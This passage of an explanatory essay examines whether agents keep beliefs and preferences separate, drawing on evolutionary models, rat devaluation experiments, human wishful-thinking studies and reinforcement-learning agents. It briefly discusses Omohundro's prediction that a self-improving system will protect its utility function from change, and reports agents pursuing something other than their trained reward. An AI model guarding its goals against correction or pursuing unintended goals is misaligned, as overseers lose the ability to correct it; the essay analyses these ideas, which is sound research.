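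The separate design saves space only if the goals are short. A goal that assigns its own value to each of the 100 situations takes 100 numbers to write down, as many as it would add to the table. With 100 such goals, the separate design would need 10,400 entries, slightly more than the table. Omohundro's remark that an explicit utility function takes few resources may therefore hold for a simple goal like winning chess games, but not for goals as complicated as most people's.

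A model is easier to update than a table when the world changes. If a bridge collapses, the system only has to correct the model's entries for moves that cross it. Any of the table's 10,000 entries might now be wrong, and the system couldn't work out which without a model.

### Wanting the means

Economists have also modelled evolution as a designer with limited resources. In *Information, Evolution and Utility* (2006), Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels asked why people want so many things other than offspring. In their model, evolution can shape what an animal wants but can't make its decisions. An animal that understood perfectly how its actions affected its chances of reproducing would do best to value only reproduction. An animal with imperfect beliefs does better if it also values some of the means to reproduction.

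Suppose that climbing for fruit lowers an animal's reproductive success by 1 unit and eating the fruit usually raises it by 3. The animal has too little experience to know this and estimates the benefit at 0.5, so it stays on the ground. If it also values the pleasure of eating fruit at 1 unit, the fruit is worth 1.5 to it and it climbs. But when it is already full and correctly estimates the benefit of more fruit at 0.3, the same pleasure raises the fruit's value to 1.3, and it climbs at a net loss of 0.7 units of reproductive success. An animal with accurate beliefs would do better without this taste for fruit, but one that underestimates the benefit does better with it as long as it is usually hungry.

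The taste for fruit makes up for a belief that the animal lacks. The animal may still store its beliefs and desires separately, and learning more about fruit need not change the taste. But its utility function contains information about its ancestors' world that it can't update. If fruit stopped helping it to reproduce, it would learn this and still climb for fruit. Samuelson and Swinkels used the same approach to explain why people's utilities often depend on tempting options that they don't choose.

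A forum post, *Contra “Strong Coherence”*, takes the fact that mammals value means to reproduction for their own sake as strong evidence against describing minds in terms of goals. Samuelson and Swinkels's model suggests a weaker conclusion, since an animal can maximise a utility function even if evolution put means to reproduction in that function.

### Biased beliefs or biased actions

Imperfect creatures might also benefit from false beliefs. In *The Evolution of Overconfidence* (2011), Dominic Johnson and James Fowler modelled two individuals who can each claim a resource. If only one claims it, he gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, which harms them both, and the stronger one wins the resource. Each claims the resource if he thinks he is stronger, but neither can judge the other's strength exactly. Johnson and Fowler found that selection favours individuals who overestimate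 their own strength if the resource is valuable enough compared with the harm from fighting.

Suppose a fruit tree is worth 10 and a fight costs each animal 2. An animal with a 0.4 chance of being stronger would gain 0.4 × 10 − 2 = 2 on average by fighting, so it should claim the tree even though it will probably lose. Under Johnson and Fowler's rule, it stays away if its beliefs are accurate. If it adds 0.3 to its estimate of its chance, it claims the tree whenever its real chance is above 0.2, the break-even point.

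In *On Evolutionary Explanations of Cognitive Biases* (2013), James Marshall and colleagues objected that such behaviour doesn't require a biased belief. An animal could estimate its chances accurately and claim the tree whenever they exceeded 0.2. It would act exactly like the overconfident animal, so selection on this choice alone couldn't favour one over the other. In the original model, overconfidence helps because the animals must decide by whether they think they are stronger, without weighing the prize against the cost.

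The two animals behave differently when the stakes change. If the cost of a fight rises to 6, the break-even chance becomes 0.6. The accurate animal can recalculate, but the overconfident one still claims the tree at any chance above 0.2. If it uses the same estimate of its strength to judge jumps, it may also try to cross ravines that are too wide. An animal that uses one belief for many decisions therefore has a reason to keep that belief accurate and let the stakes affect only the choice. Johnson and several colleagues replied that evolution is constrained by the mechanisms animals already have, so a biased belief may be the best available way to avoid the more harmful mistakes.

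### World models that are accurate only where it matters

Value can also affect which parts of the world an agent models at all. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Christopher Grimm and colleagues argued that an agent with limited capacity should model only what it needs to calculate values correctly, rather than try to predict everything. They call a model *value equivalent* to the environment, for a given set of policies and value functions, if both give the same result whenever the agent takes one step with one of those policies and evaluates what follows with one of those functions. They used this principle to explain the success of systems such as MuZero, a game-playing program.

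For example, suppose the true chances for a trip north are 0.3 for a full basket, 0.2 for a half basket and 0.5 for an empty one. If the machine values these at its usual 10, 4 and 0, the trip is worth 0.3 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 3.8. A smaller model that leaves out half baskets and gives a full one a 0.38 chance also values the trip at 3.8, so it serves the machine equally well.

But this smaller model works only for those values. If a half basket became worth 8, the trip would be worth 4.6, but the smaller model would still give 3.8. Even if the machine had separate registers for its model and its values, an engineer who edited the values would get the wrong behaviour, because whoever built the model had relied on the old ones. This kind of mixing is easy to miss because the machine's layout doesn't show it.

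Grimm and colleagues also showed that a larger set of policies and value functions leaves fewer equivalent models, until only the true one remains. Two value functions are enough in the example. A model that gives an expected value of 3.8 when a half basket is worth 4, and 4.6 when it is worth 8, must assign half baskets a probability of 0.2 and full ones 0.3. An agent that has to serve many goals therefore needs a world model that doesn't depend on any one of them.

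### Beliefs that are pleasant to hold

The last of these models, from *Optimal Expectations* (2005) by the economists Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker, is about people who enjoy looking forward to good things, and it does not involve limited computation. Such a person is happier now if she expects a better future, but false beliefs lead her to make worse decisions. Brunnermeier and Parker worked out which beliefs would give her the highest average well-being, given both effects.

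Suppose a farmer plants a field whose true chance of a successful harvest is 0.5. She chooses an effort *a* between 0 and 1. A successful harvest gives her 10*a* in utility, and the effort reduces her utility by 5*a*² whether or not the harvest succeeds. Her best effort equals her probability of success, whatever that is. She also gets enjoyment from anticipation, equal to a fifth of the utility she expects.

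| Her probability of success | Real expected utility of the harvest | Enjoyment from anticipation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.25 | 0.25 | 1.50 |
| 0.6 | 1.20 | 0.36 | 1.56 |
| 0.7 | 1.05 | 0.49 | 1.54 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.81 | 1.26 |

The total is highest at a probability of 0.625. A little optimism helps because her effort is best when she believes the truth, so a small change in effort barely lowers her real expected utility. Raising her probability from 0.5 to 0.51 lowers it by 0.0005 and adds about 0.01 in anticipation. Brunnermeier and Parker show that this happens in general, so some optimism is usually optimal for such people. They don't explain how anyone would come to hold these beliefs, and it would take experiments to find out whether people do.

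The farmer's ideal beliefs depend on what she wants, so they violate independent updating. The realistic fruit-gathering machine, by contrast, chose not to overwrite its probability of fruit, because it valued only baskets. If its utility also depended on how good it expected the future to be, it could have a reason, by its present utility function, to make itself mildly optimistic. Omohundro's argument from lost resources doesn't rule this out, because the machine would be trading some fruit for something else it wants.

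### Which assumptions favour separation

In these models, independent updating does better when an agent uses the same beliefs for many decisions with different stakes, can weigh those stakes correctly, and doesn't care about its beliefs for their own sake. Separate storage does better when the agent has enough time to plan and either has many goals that are short to state or lives in a world that keeps changing. A fixed response or a cached value does better when the task is narrow and stable and the agent has to act quickly. If the agent can't learn some important fact, its designer may do better to build that fact into its preferences.

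The condition about goals is hard to reconcile with Omohundro's other prediction, that a self-improving system will protect its utility function from change. A system that succeeds in this has only one fundamental goal, and with a single goal the table needs fewer entries than separate storage does. The system could still have many temporary subgoals, such as reaching a particular field or obtaining a tool, and a general world model would help it pursue them. But these are instrumental preferences, so the saving is a reason to keep the world model separate from the current subgoals. The system would need another reason, such as a changing environment, to store its fundamental preferences separately too.

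## Experiments on animals and people

Psychologists have been testing animals for separate storage since the early 1980s, with the same kind of test that would expose the score-keeping machine.

### Spoiling the food

Hungry rats soon learn to press a lever for food pellets. A rat might press because it expects a pellet and wants one, or only because pressing has paid off before and has a high cached value. De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, credit Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson with the standard way to tell these apart, called *outcome devaluation*:

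1. Train the rat to press the lever for pellets.
2. Make the pellets unattractive away from the lever, either by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing them with lithium chloride, a drug that causes nausea.
3. Return the rat to the lever and count its presses while the lever delivers nothing.

The lever delivers no pellets in the third step, because otherwise any learner would discover that pressing now leads to something nasty, and its score for pressing would fall. Without pellets, a rat can hold back only by combining two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are now disgusting. All rats gradually stop pressing a lever that delivers nothing, so experimenters compare how often the lever is pressed by rats that now dislike the pellets and by rats that still like them.

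After moderate training, rats press less for the spoiled food, as a learner that stores preferences and beliefs separately should. Dickinson and his colleagues found that after long training, rats keep pressing for food they no longer want. The usual explanation is that two systems compete to control behaviour. A goal-directed system predicts what an action will bring, while a habit system ties the action directly to the surroundings, and repetition shifts control to the habit system.

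Later experiments suggest that the effect of practice is less simple. Iguchi (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, trained groups of 10 or 11 rats for 2, 8 or 16 days. Only the 8-day group pressed less for the devalued food. The 16-day result fits the usual explanation, but the 2-day result doesn't, because under that explanation the rats should have started out goal-directed.

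Other rats stayed goal-directed for much longer. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, pressing a lever produced pellets only while a tone was on. The rats pressed 30 to 40 times a minute during the tone and at most 10 times a minute otherwise. After 4, 22 or even 66 sessions, rats that a drug had made sick after they ate the pellets pressed less than rats that had received the pellets and the drug on separate days. Yet in *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, where the lever slid into the chamber at the start of each trial, 13 rats were sensitive to devaluation after one session and had lost this sensitivity by the sixth. The amount of practice therefore can't alone determine whether a rat relies on a cached value.

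A rat can also rely on both systems in the same test. *Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure is reversed by D1* describes rats that kept pressing the lever for food that had made them sick but went to the food tray less often than rats that still liked the food. When the lever began delivering the food again, rats not given a dopamine-blocking drug also pressed less, as expected if a cached value falls after bad results.

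Lesion studies in rats and brain scans of people suggest that planning and habit depend on partly different circuits. In one study that de Wit and colleagues cite, people with stronger estimated connections between the caudate and the ventromedial prefrontal cortex did better on a devaluation task, and people with stronger estimated connections between the posterior putamen and the premotor cortex did worse. But this evidence doesn't show that the planning system stores its beliefs and preferences in different places, which Omohundro's prediction requires.

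### A sudden taste for salt

Experiments on salt reverse devaluation by making a bad outcome good, and their results are harder to explain with cached values. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but they seek it out when their bodies are short of sodium. In 2013, Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge reported that rats that had learned to avoid a cue for very salty water approached the cue the first time they were short of sodium.

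A cached value can't explain this, because until then the cue had predicted only something unpleasant. Its value should have been low, and the rats had had no chance to raise it by trying salt in their new state. Earlier experiments had found much the same with flavours. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes rats that learned to associate a bitter or sour taste with salt. Once they lacked sodium, they sought out and drank the bitter or sour liquid by itself, though it contained no salt and they had never tasted salt while depleted.

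The rats must therefore have stored what the cue predicted separately from how much they wanted it. But their behavior doesn't require planning. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* traces one alternative explanation to the psychologist Frederick Toates, who suggested in the 1980s that a learned cue interacts directly with the body's current state. On this theory, a cue for food becomes attractive when the animal is hungry, much as food itself tastes better then. The animal has to learn that the cue goes with salt, but it doesn't need a model of what each action will lead to. The body may also have special mechanisms for salt, so rats might not revalue a cue for an arbitrary reward as quickly.

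The rat goes from avoiding salt to wanting it without receiving new evidence about salt, but its fundamental preferences need not have changed. We can describe them as covering combinations of salt and bodily state, with "salt when short of sodium" always worth more than "salt when not." This is state-dependent utility again, with the rat's body in place of the weather. Under this description, the rat's preferences stayed the same throughout and independent updating holds.

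### The two-step task

Researchers who study people often use a different test, the *two-step task*, which Nathaniel Daw and colleagues introduced in 2011. Researchers call a learner *model-free* if it relies on cached values and *model-based* if it uses a world model to predict the results of its actions. In the task, a participant first chooses between two options, left and right. As *Active inference and the two-step task* explains, each option leads to one of two second stages with a probability of 0.7, and otherwise to the other. There the participant makes another choice, which may or may not be rewarded. The chances of a reward drift over time, so the participant has to keep learning.

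Suppose left leads to a green screen with probability 0.7 and a yellow one with probability 0.3, and right does the reverse. A participant chooses left, gets the yellow screen, and wins. A model-free learner raises its score for left and chooses left again. A model-based learner raises its estimate for yellow, which right is more likely to reach. If it now estimates that the best yellow option pays off with probability 0.8 and the best green one with probability 0.5, then right is worth 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.71 and left is worth 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.59, so it switches to right even though left was just followed by a win.

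Daw and colleagues found that people's choices showed signs of both kinds of learning. Winning made people more likely to repeat their first choice, but the effect was smaller when an unusual transition had led to the win. Many researchers concluded that people use both kinds of learning side by side.

That conclusion depends on details of the task. *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results* (Feher da Silva and Hare, 2018) showed that fairly small changes to the design can make a purely model-free learner produce the pattern that researchers usually attribute to planning. In 2020 the same researchers reported that a purely model-based learner that misunderstands the task can look like a mixture of model-based and model-free learning, and that many participants did misunderstand it. With fuller instructions, participants made mostly model-based choices. So the apparent mixture may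 partly reflect planning with a wrong model of the task.

Another limitation is that the task keeps the value of a reward fixed and varies only the chance of getting it. The task can show that people store beliefs about where each choice leads, but not whether they could change what the reward is worth without relearning their choices. Testing that requires devaluation experiments on people.

### Trying to give people habits

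In 2009, Elizabeth Tricomi and colleagues reported that people form habits through long practice much as rats do. Their participants pressed keys for two snacks, ate their fill of one, and then could press for both again. The 15 people who had practised for three days adjusted their pressing less than the 16 who had practised for one.

De Wit and colleagues tried to produce the same effect in five experiments between 2011 and 2016, two of which used Tricomi's task, and failed every time. In one, 74 Cambridge students learned to avoid a shock to either wrist by pressing a foot pedal when a warning appeared on that side of a screen. One group practised twice with each warning and the other 33 times. The experimenters then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, told the participants, and tested whether they still pressed the pedal for that side. The group with more practice was no more likely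 to press it. Each experiment had at least 24 people per group, which gave it about an 80% chance of detecting an effect roughly half as large as Tricomi's.

In *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025) tried a different test, in which responding prevents the reward it used to earn. This test also failed to reveal habits. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* reports more success with a game that participants played on their phones in daily life. Longer training made them less sensitive to devaluation, although the most engaged players, who got the most practice and the most rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. In an exploratory analysis, model-free learning was associated with goal-directed behaviour rather than habit, so the two-step task and the devaluation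 test may not measure the same thing.

*Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025) describes a way to produce inflexible responses within about an hour. The experimenters had to exclude around half the participants from the first version and around 30% from a revised one, and they had not yet compared the results with people's habits outside the laboratory.

These failures don't mean that people lack cached values. A participant who knows that an electrode is disconnected can deliberately stop herself from pressing, even if she has an urge to press. The test shows only which system controlled her response. Similarly, people with obsessive-compulsive disorder tend to keep responding after devaluation, which could reflect stronger habits or weaker goal-directed control. De Wit and colleagues think their results support weaker control. The evidence so far suggests that healthy people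 given clear instructions and simple tasks can usually apply a new preference at once, though a few days of practice may be too little to match a habit that someone has had for years.

### Do people believe what they want to believe?

Devaluation experiments test whether a learner can revise its preferences without relearning how to act. Independent updating also requires that preferences not bias beliefs. Economists have tested this by giving people a stake in facts they cannot influence.

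In *Wishful Thinking*, Mayraz (2011) showed 145 Oxford students charts of past wheat prices and asked them to predict a later price between £4,000 and £16,000. He told half the groups that they were farmers, who would earn more if the price was high, and the other half that they were bakers, who would earn more if it was low. Everyone saw the same 12 charts and received a bonus for accuracy. On average, the farmers predicted prices £452 higher than the bakers did (standard error £123), a gap of about 4% of the possible range.

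Cautious participants had a reason to predict the price they didn't want, as insurance. A farmer who predicted a low price would get the accuracy bonus when his wheat sold badly. Mayraz left out 13 students who admitted to shading their answers, and including them reduced the gap to £390. The gap was larger for charts that students found hard to predict (£635) than for the others (£269).

Mayraz also varied the maximum accuracy bonus to test the theory of optimal expectations, in which people balance the pleasure of a hopeful belief against the losses from a bad decision. On that theory, raising the bonus from £1 to £5 should have cut the gap to a fifth of its size. Instead, the estimated gap rose from £298 with a £1 bonus to £569 with £2 and £645 with £5. The increase could easily be due to chance, but the results were hard to reconcile with the predicted fall. If people's beliefs lean toward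 what they want, people don't seem to choose the size of the bias by weighing what it could lose them.

Other experiments with money found no such bias. Barron (2021), in *Belief updating*, used two urns, one with five blue balls and three red, the other with three blue and five red. Participants knew the starting probability of each urn, then saw five draws from the one the computer had chosen, reporting their beliefs after each. Some of them would be paid more if the computer had chosen a particular urn. If the starting probability is 0.5, a blue ball should raise the probability of the mostly blue urn to 5/8, or 0.625. If that urn paid more, someone who counted good news double would update as if two blue balls had been drawn, to 25/34, or about 0.74. After correcting for the insurance motive, Barron found that people gave good and bad news about the same weight. On average they came close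 to Bayes' rule, though individuals varied a great deal. Coutts (2017), in *Good News and Bad News are Still News*, found that people gave bad news more weight.

In *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (2024), Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues suspected that earlier laboratory studies of wishful thinking had found mixed results because they offered people gains, whereas wishful thinking might mainly relieve anxiety. In their first experiment, 60 people saw a striped patch for 0.15 seconds and had to say whether it tilted left or right. Before each trial, they learned which tilt carried a one-third chance of a mild electric shock. Their answers didn't affect that risk, but they earned money for accuracy.

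They identified 72.3% of the safe patches correctly and 68.6% of the dangerous ones. Since the dangerous tilt was sometimes left and sometimes right, a habit of favouring one side can't explain the difference. Later experiments, which the team ran online, replaced the shocks with money:

| What was at stake | Participants | What they had to judge | Loss of accuracy when the truth was unwelcome (percentage points) |
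|---|---|---|---|
| Electric shock | 60 | Tilt of one patch | 4.1 |
| Losing money | 221 | Tilt of one patch | 16.5 |
| Losing money | 426 | Overall tilt of eight patches | 4.3 |
| Losing money | 407 | Main colour of 100 dots | 8.5 |
| Losing money | 300 | Tilt of one patch | 14 |
| Gaining money | 300 | Tilt of one patch | −5 |

The last two rows come from one experiment in which both groups faced the same possible final earnings. One group started with £16 and lost 50p each time the bad pattern appeared, while the other started with nothing and gained 50p each time the good one appeared. Only the first group showed wishful thinking. The second group's slight pessimism may have been insurance, since it was small and statistically insignificant among people who said they liked risk.

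This helps to explain the conflicting results about gains, but it doesn't support Mayraz's result. His farmers and bakers stood to gain, and Engelmann and colleagues report that a later study failed to replicate his finding and found apparent pessimism instead. They also cite a 2007 meta-analysis in which people's wishes affected the outcomes they predicted but not the probabilities they stated. The evidence for wishful thinking about losses is stronger because it held up across several tasks, though one research group produced all of it.

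The effect on people's probabilities may be smaller than the table suggests. Participants in the shock experiment also reported how confident they were. The dangerous pattern appeared half the time, so an agent that conditioned correctly would give it an average probability of 50%. Participants gave it an average of 48.6%. A small shift in belief can change many answers when people are close to undecided, and the bias was strongest for the patterns that were hardest to see. Barron's participants knew the exact contents of both urns, so their wishes may have had less influence on how they read the evidence.

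### What the subjects could not change

In Engelmann and colleagues' experiments, raising the accuracy bonus as much as two-hundredfold did not generally reduce wishful thinking. People took longer to answer and said they concentrated harder, but in most tasks they were no more accurate. The exception was the task with 100 dots, which participants could look at for up to 40 seconds. Some counted the dots, which gave them better evidence but did not remove the process that biased their reading of it. Among those who counted only sometimes, a higher bonus reduced wishful thinking.

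A system that could edit its own program might be able to remove that process. In the experiment with the largest bias, Engelmann and colleagues estimated the bias's expected cost at about £0.87 when the bonus was high and the truth was unwelcome. A participant who cared only about money would have a reason to remove the bias if she could, but one who also valued feeling less anxious while she waited might keep it. The experiments can't show which people would choose, because nobody could offer them the choice.

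Omohundro expected evolved animals to keep faults that natural selection had not acted against, so a rat that presses for spoiled food because of a cached value is not a counterexample to his claim about self-improving systems. The rat's behavior does refute the stronger claim that any capable learner must rely on separate beliefs and preferences for everything it does. Some rats kept pressing but avoided the food tray, which shows that a learner can rely on a cached value for one action and on separate beliefs and preferences for another.

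Whether such a mixture would survive redesign depends on trade-offs that these experiments don't measure. Pressing for spoiled food wastes a few minutes of a rat's effort, while a habit may save it from working out what to do on thousands of ordinary occasions. The balance reflects how fast neurons work and how much energy a brain uses, and evolution could reach it only by modifying existing brains. A machine with faster planning or memory that used fewer resources could face quite different trade-offs, and it could replace a mechanism outright instead of adapting it.

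## Experiments on trained artificial agents

Engineers can train an artificial agent from scratch on a reward they choose, then read and overwrite the numbers inside it, which psychologists cannot do with a rat. This lets them examine what training produces when the agent isn't required to keep its preferences separate from its beliefs. They can also build agents that do keep the two separate, and see what those agents gain from it.

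### What Q-learning stores

*Q-learning*, a standard model-free method, keeps a score Q(s, a) for taking each action a in each state s. After every step, the agent revises the score of the action it has just taken:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here r is the reward the agent received, s′ is the state it reached, and max Q(s′, a′) is its highest score for any action there. The number α sets how much each update changes the score, and γ, which is less than 1, discounts later rewards.

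Suppose the fruit-gathering machine has to cross a bridge to reach the northern trees. Its score is 5 for crossing and 10 for picking fruit on the other side. If α is 0.1 and γ is 0.9, one crossing raises the score for crossing to 5 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.9 × 10 − 5) = 5.4. After many crossings, that score settles at 9. The 9 combines how much a basket is worth, where the bridge leads and how long the trip takes, and the machine records none of these separately. If baskets lose half their value, the score for picking has to fall before the score for crossing can fall.

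*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (Letcher, Fellows and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of what such scores leave out. In a maze whose only reward is 1 at the exit, a square at distance d from the exit has value γ^d. Two squares at the same distance have the same value, so which of them a move leads to cannot be determined from the move's score.

The scores can still reflect a good deal of knowledge. Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, studied an agent trained on reward alone in Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional version of Minecraft. Its value estimates depended on whether it met the requirements for collecting a diamond, and they reflected how food and water affect health. Naderi and colleagues call this a world model. But as with any cached value, these beliefs are mixed with preferences.

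### Storing predictions apart from rewards

In 1993, the neuroscientist Peter Dayan proposed the *successor representation*, a compromise between cached values and a full world model. For each pair of states s and s′, the agent learns M(s, s′), the number of visits it expects to make to s′ starting from s, with later visits discounted. It stores the reward for each state, R(s′), separately. The value of s is the sum of M(s, s′) × R(s′) over all states s′.

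Suppose an east gate leads to a crossroads between a pear orchard and a plum orchard, and a west gate leads only to a berry patch. Pears are worth 10 to the machine, plums 2 and berries 5, so it learns to go through the east gate and turn toward the pears. Ignoring discounting, it now predicts one visit to the pears from the east gate and one to the berries from the west gate. If the value of pears drops to 3, it recalculates the east gate's value as 3 and the west gate's as 5, and switches to the west gate without any new trials. It would therefore pass the devaluation test that psychologists use on rats.

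Suppose instead that pears drop to 0 and plums rise to 8. The best plan is now to go through the east gate and turn toward the plums. But the machine predicts that after the east gate it will turn toward the pears, as it always has, so it scores east at 0 and goes west for 5. Its predictions depend on its old policy as well as on the world, and it chose that policy because of its old preferences. An agent's predictions can therefore depend on its old preferences even if it stores predictions and rewards in separate tables.

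### Training on many goals

An agent that has learned to pursue several goals has to take account of more of the world than an agent with one. Letcher and colleagues worked out when the scores such an agent gives to actions determine a single world model. Q-learning adjusts an agent's scores until they fit the world. Their method, *P-learning*, does the reverse, adjusting a candidate world model until it would produce the agent's scores. Each goal supplies one equation about where an action leads. In a world with finitely many states, where each action has only one possible result in a given state, one goal is enough, provided that no two states look equally good to the agent. If results depend on chance, the agent generally needs at least as many goals as there are states.

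In practice, fewer goals were often enough. In a small four-room grid world, P-learning recovered the rules almost perfectly from one goal when moves were certain, four when wind disturbed them, and 20 when the agent could be teleported. With a simulated robot arm, four goals about the arm's position produced an accurate model. Letcher and colleagues then trained new policies entirely inside that model. These came close to the best possible performance at reaching particular rotation speeds, a task the original agent had never practised.

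In another experiment, agents learned to control a car that has to build up speed to climb a hill. Agents trained to reach positions and agents trained to reach velocities encoded nearly identical models. This is some evidence that what an agent wants need not distort what it learns about the world. However, P-learning requires the reward for each goal, so it can separate beliefs from preferences only if someone already knows the preferences and provides them. The robot arm's original agent also had no way to use the extracted model.

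### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved a similar result for agents of any internal design. Their agent chooses an action based on a goal and its history so far. A goal can be a chain of subgoals, such as reaching a certain state and then taking a certain action, or a set of alternative chains, any one of which counts as success. The goal's *depth* is the number of subgoals in its longest chain.

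Suppose that for every goal up to depth n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. An observer can then use its policy to estimate the probability P that any given action in any given state leads to any given outcome. The error is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.3 and δ is 0.1, the estimate is within about 0.10 of P at a depth of 50 and within about 0.03 at a depth of 500. An agent that achieves only a tenth of the best success rate still gives an estimate within about 0.10 if it maintains that rate on chains of 442 subgoals. But the theorem allows the agent to be ignorant of rare events. If P is 0.01, the bound at a depth of 50 and δ of 0.1 is about 0.02, which is larger than P itself, so the agent need not have learned that the outcome can happen.

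The proof describes how to extract the probabilities. Suppose each trip north has a 0.3 chance of yielding a full basket, independently of the other trips, and an observer wants to recover that number from the machine's choices:

1. He asks the machine to make 100 trips north and offers it two ways to succeed. It can bring back at most r full baskets, or more than r.
2. He requires a different first move for each option, such as ringing a bell for "at most r." The first move shows which option the machine is attempting, so he never has to wait for the trips.
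3. He starts with r at 0 and raises it until the machine rings the bell.

The machine should switch when r reaches the median number of full baskets, which is 30. The observer's estimate is then (30 − 0.5) / 100 = 0.295.

However, Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is short-sighted, meaning that it is optimal only for goals about the next state, an observer cannot work out any limits on these probabilities from its policy. The machine may go north because a full basket is more likely there than in the south, but it would do the same whether the chances were 0.3 in the north and 0.1 in the south, or 0.9 and 0.8.

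Richens and colleagues tested the extraction in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents learned from 500 to 10,000 random steps. With 10,000 steps, the average error in the extracted probabilities fell from 0.066 for chains of 10 to 0.031 for chains of 200, and longer chains did not reduce it further. With 500 steps, the error never fell below 0.155, presumably because the agents had learned so little. The extraction worked even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. Because these agents planned with an explicit world model from the start, the experiment shows that an observer can recover a model from behaviour, but it does not show that model-free training produces one.

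### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues conclude that any general agent must have learned a world model. This contradicts the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour doesn't need internal representations. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended their theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see everything around them. *World Models in Pieces* (2026), however, argues that agents may need an accurate model only of the transitions that decide whether they succeed.

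The theorem is about the information in a policy, not how the agent stores it, so it would hold even for a large enough lookup table. Richens and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that an agent uses its world model to plan.

Their setting also assumes part of the separation, because the agent receives its goal as an input. An observer who gives it a goal has to trust that the agent understands the goal as intended. If the agent had confused full baskets with empty ones, it would switch at 70 instead of 30, and the observer would put the chance of a full basket at 0.695. Levine cites experiments by Lauro Langosco and colleagues in which agents whose surroundings changed after training pursued something other than the reward they had trained on.

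### Plans inside a Sokoban player

Researchers can avoid some of these ambiguities by looking inside the agent. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) does this with a neural network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network had no explicit world model and learned by model-free reinforcement learning over 250 million steps of play.

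Bush and colleagues trained *linear probes*, simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square of the board, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, and another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Probes given the network's activity did far better than probes given only the board. When drawn on the board, the predictions based on the network's activity formed routes that mostly connected boxes to targets. These predictions became more accurate when the researchers held the agent still for five steps, as if it had used the time to improve its plan. In some puzzles, the agent replaced an obvious but blocked route with a longer one.

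The researchers then changed the plan by adding numbers to the network's activity. They marked the squares on a short route as ones the agent would never use, and pointed it toward a longer route. They counted a trial as a success only if the agent solved the puzzle by the longer route, and compared the results with those of adding random numbers of similar size:

| Layer of the network changed | Agent walked the longer route | With random numbers | Agent pushed a box the longer way | With random numbers |
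|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The plans guide the agent's behaviour, and an engineer can change them without retraining it. But they are instrumental preferences. The agent's goal was still to get boxes onto targets, and the experiment did not test whether anyone could change that goal. The plans are also hard to classify by direction of fit. An arrow pointing left on a square is a prediction that the agent will push a box left from there, but it also helps cause that push.

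*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains more of the mechanism in a Sokoban network that also learned without an explicit model. The network holds planned moves in particular channels of its activity. The connections between those channels encode how each action changes position, which is part of a world model. At an obstacle, the network produces negative values that spread back along the planned route and erase its last few steps, so that another route can replace them. The network therefore keeps its current plan in its activity and some of its knowledge of how moves work in its connections, though nobody designed it that way. This partly separates its beliefs from its plans, but not yet from its fundamental preferences.

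### A world model that depends on the policy

MuZero, a 2020 program that plays Go, chess, shogi and Atari games, has an explicit world model, but its training shapes that model around reward. The model learns to predict future rewards, the values of positions and the program's own choice of moves. It doesn't learn to predict what the board or screen will look like, which is consistent with the value equivalence principle.

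*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) tested how far these predictions extend beyond the program's usual behaviour. The researchers trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the rewards each model predicted for a series of actions with the rewards those actions actually brought. The errors were close to zero for very short series but grew with length, even for the agent's own policy. They were also larger for actions the agent was less likely to take. In the pole-balancing and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training were very inaccurate at evaluating the policies the same agents adopted later.

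These errors limited planning. When MuZero looks ahead, a second network normally suggests the moves it would usually make. When He and colleagues removed those suggestions, planning with the learned model did much worse than planning with the true rules at pole balancing, and failed completely in the other two tasks. The suggestions had kept the search close to familiar moves, where the model was more accurate.

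MuZero thus stores its model in a separate component, but where the model is accurate depends on the policy MuZero learned from its rewards. A new goal would often require unfamiliar moves, for which the model is least reliable. Jinke He and colleagues did not test new goals, and they caution that their results may not apply to models with other training objectives, such as predicting the next image. Later results from Letcher and colleagues suggest that training on several goals can also help, since the models they extracted did support new goals.

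### Supplying the goal at run time

A designer can avoid fitting the model to a reward by training it without one. V-JEPA 2, a system that learns from video, first trained on more than a million hours of internet footage. It predicts compact internal descriptions of the hidden parts of a video rather than their pixels. Its developers then used less than 62 hours of unlabelled robot video to produce V-JEPA 2-AC, which also predicts the results of a robot's actions. According to *World Models* (2026), this second stage used no task-specific training or reward.

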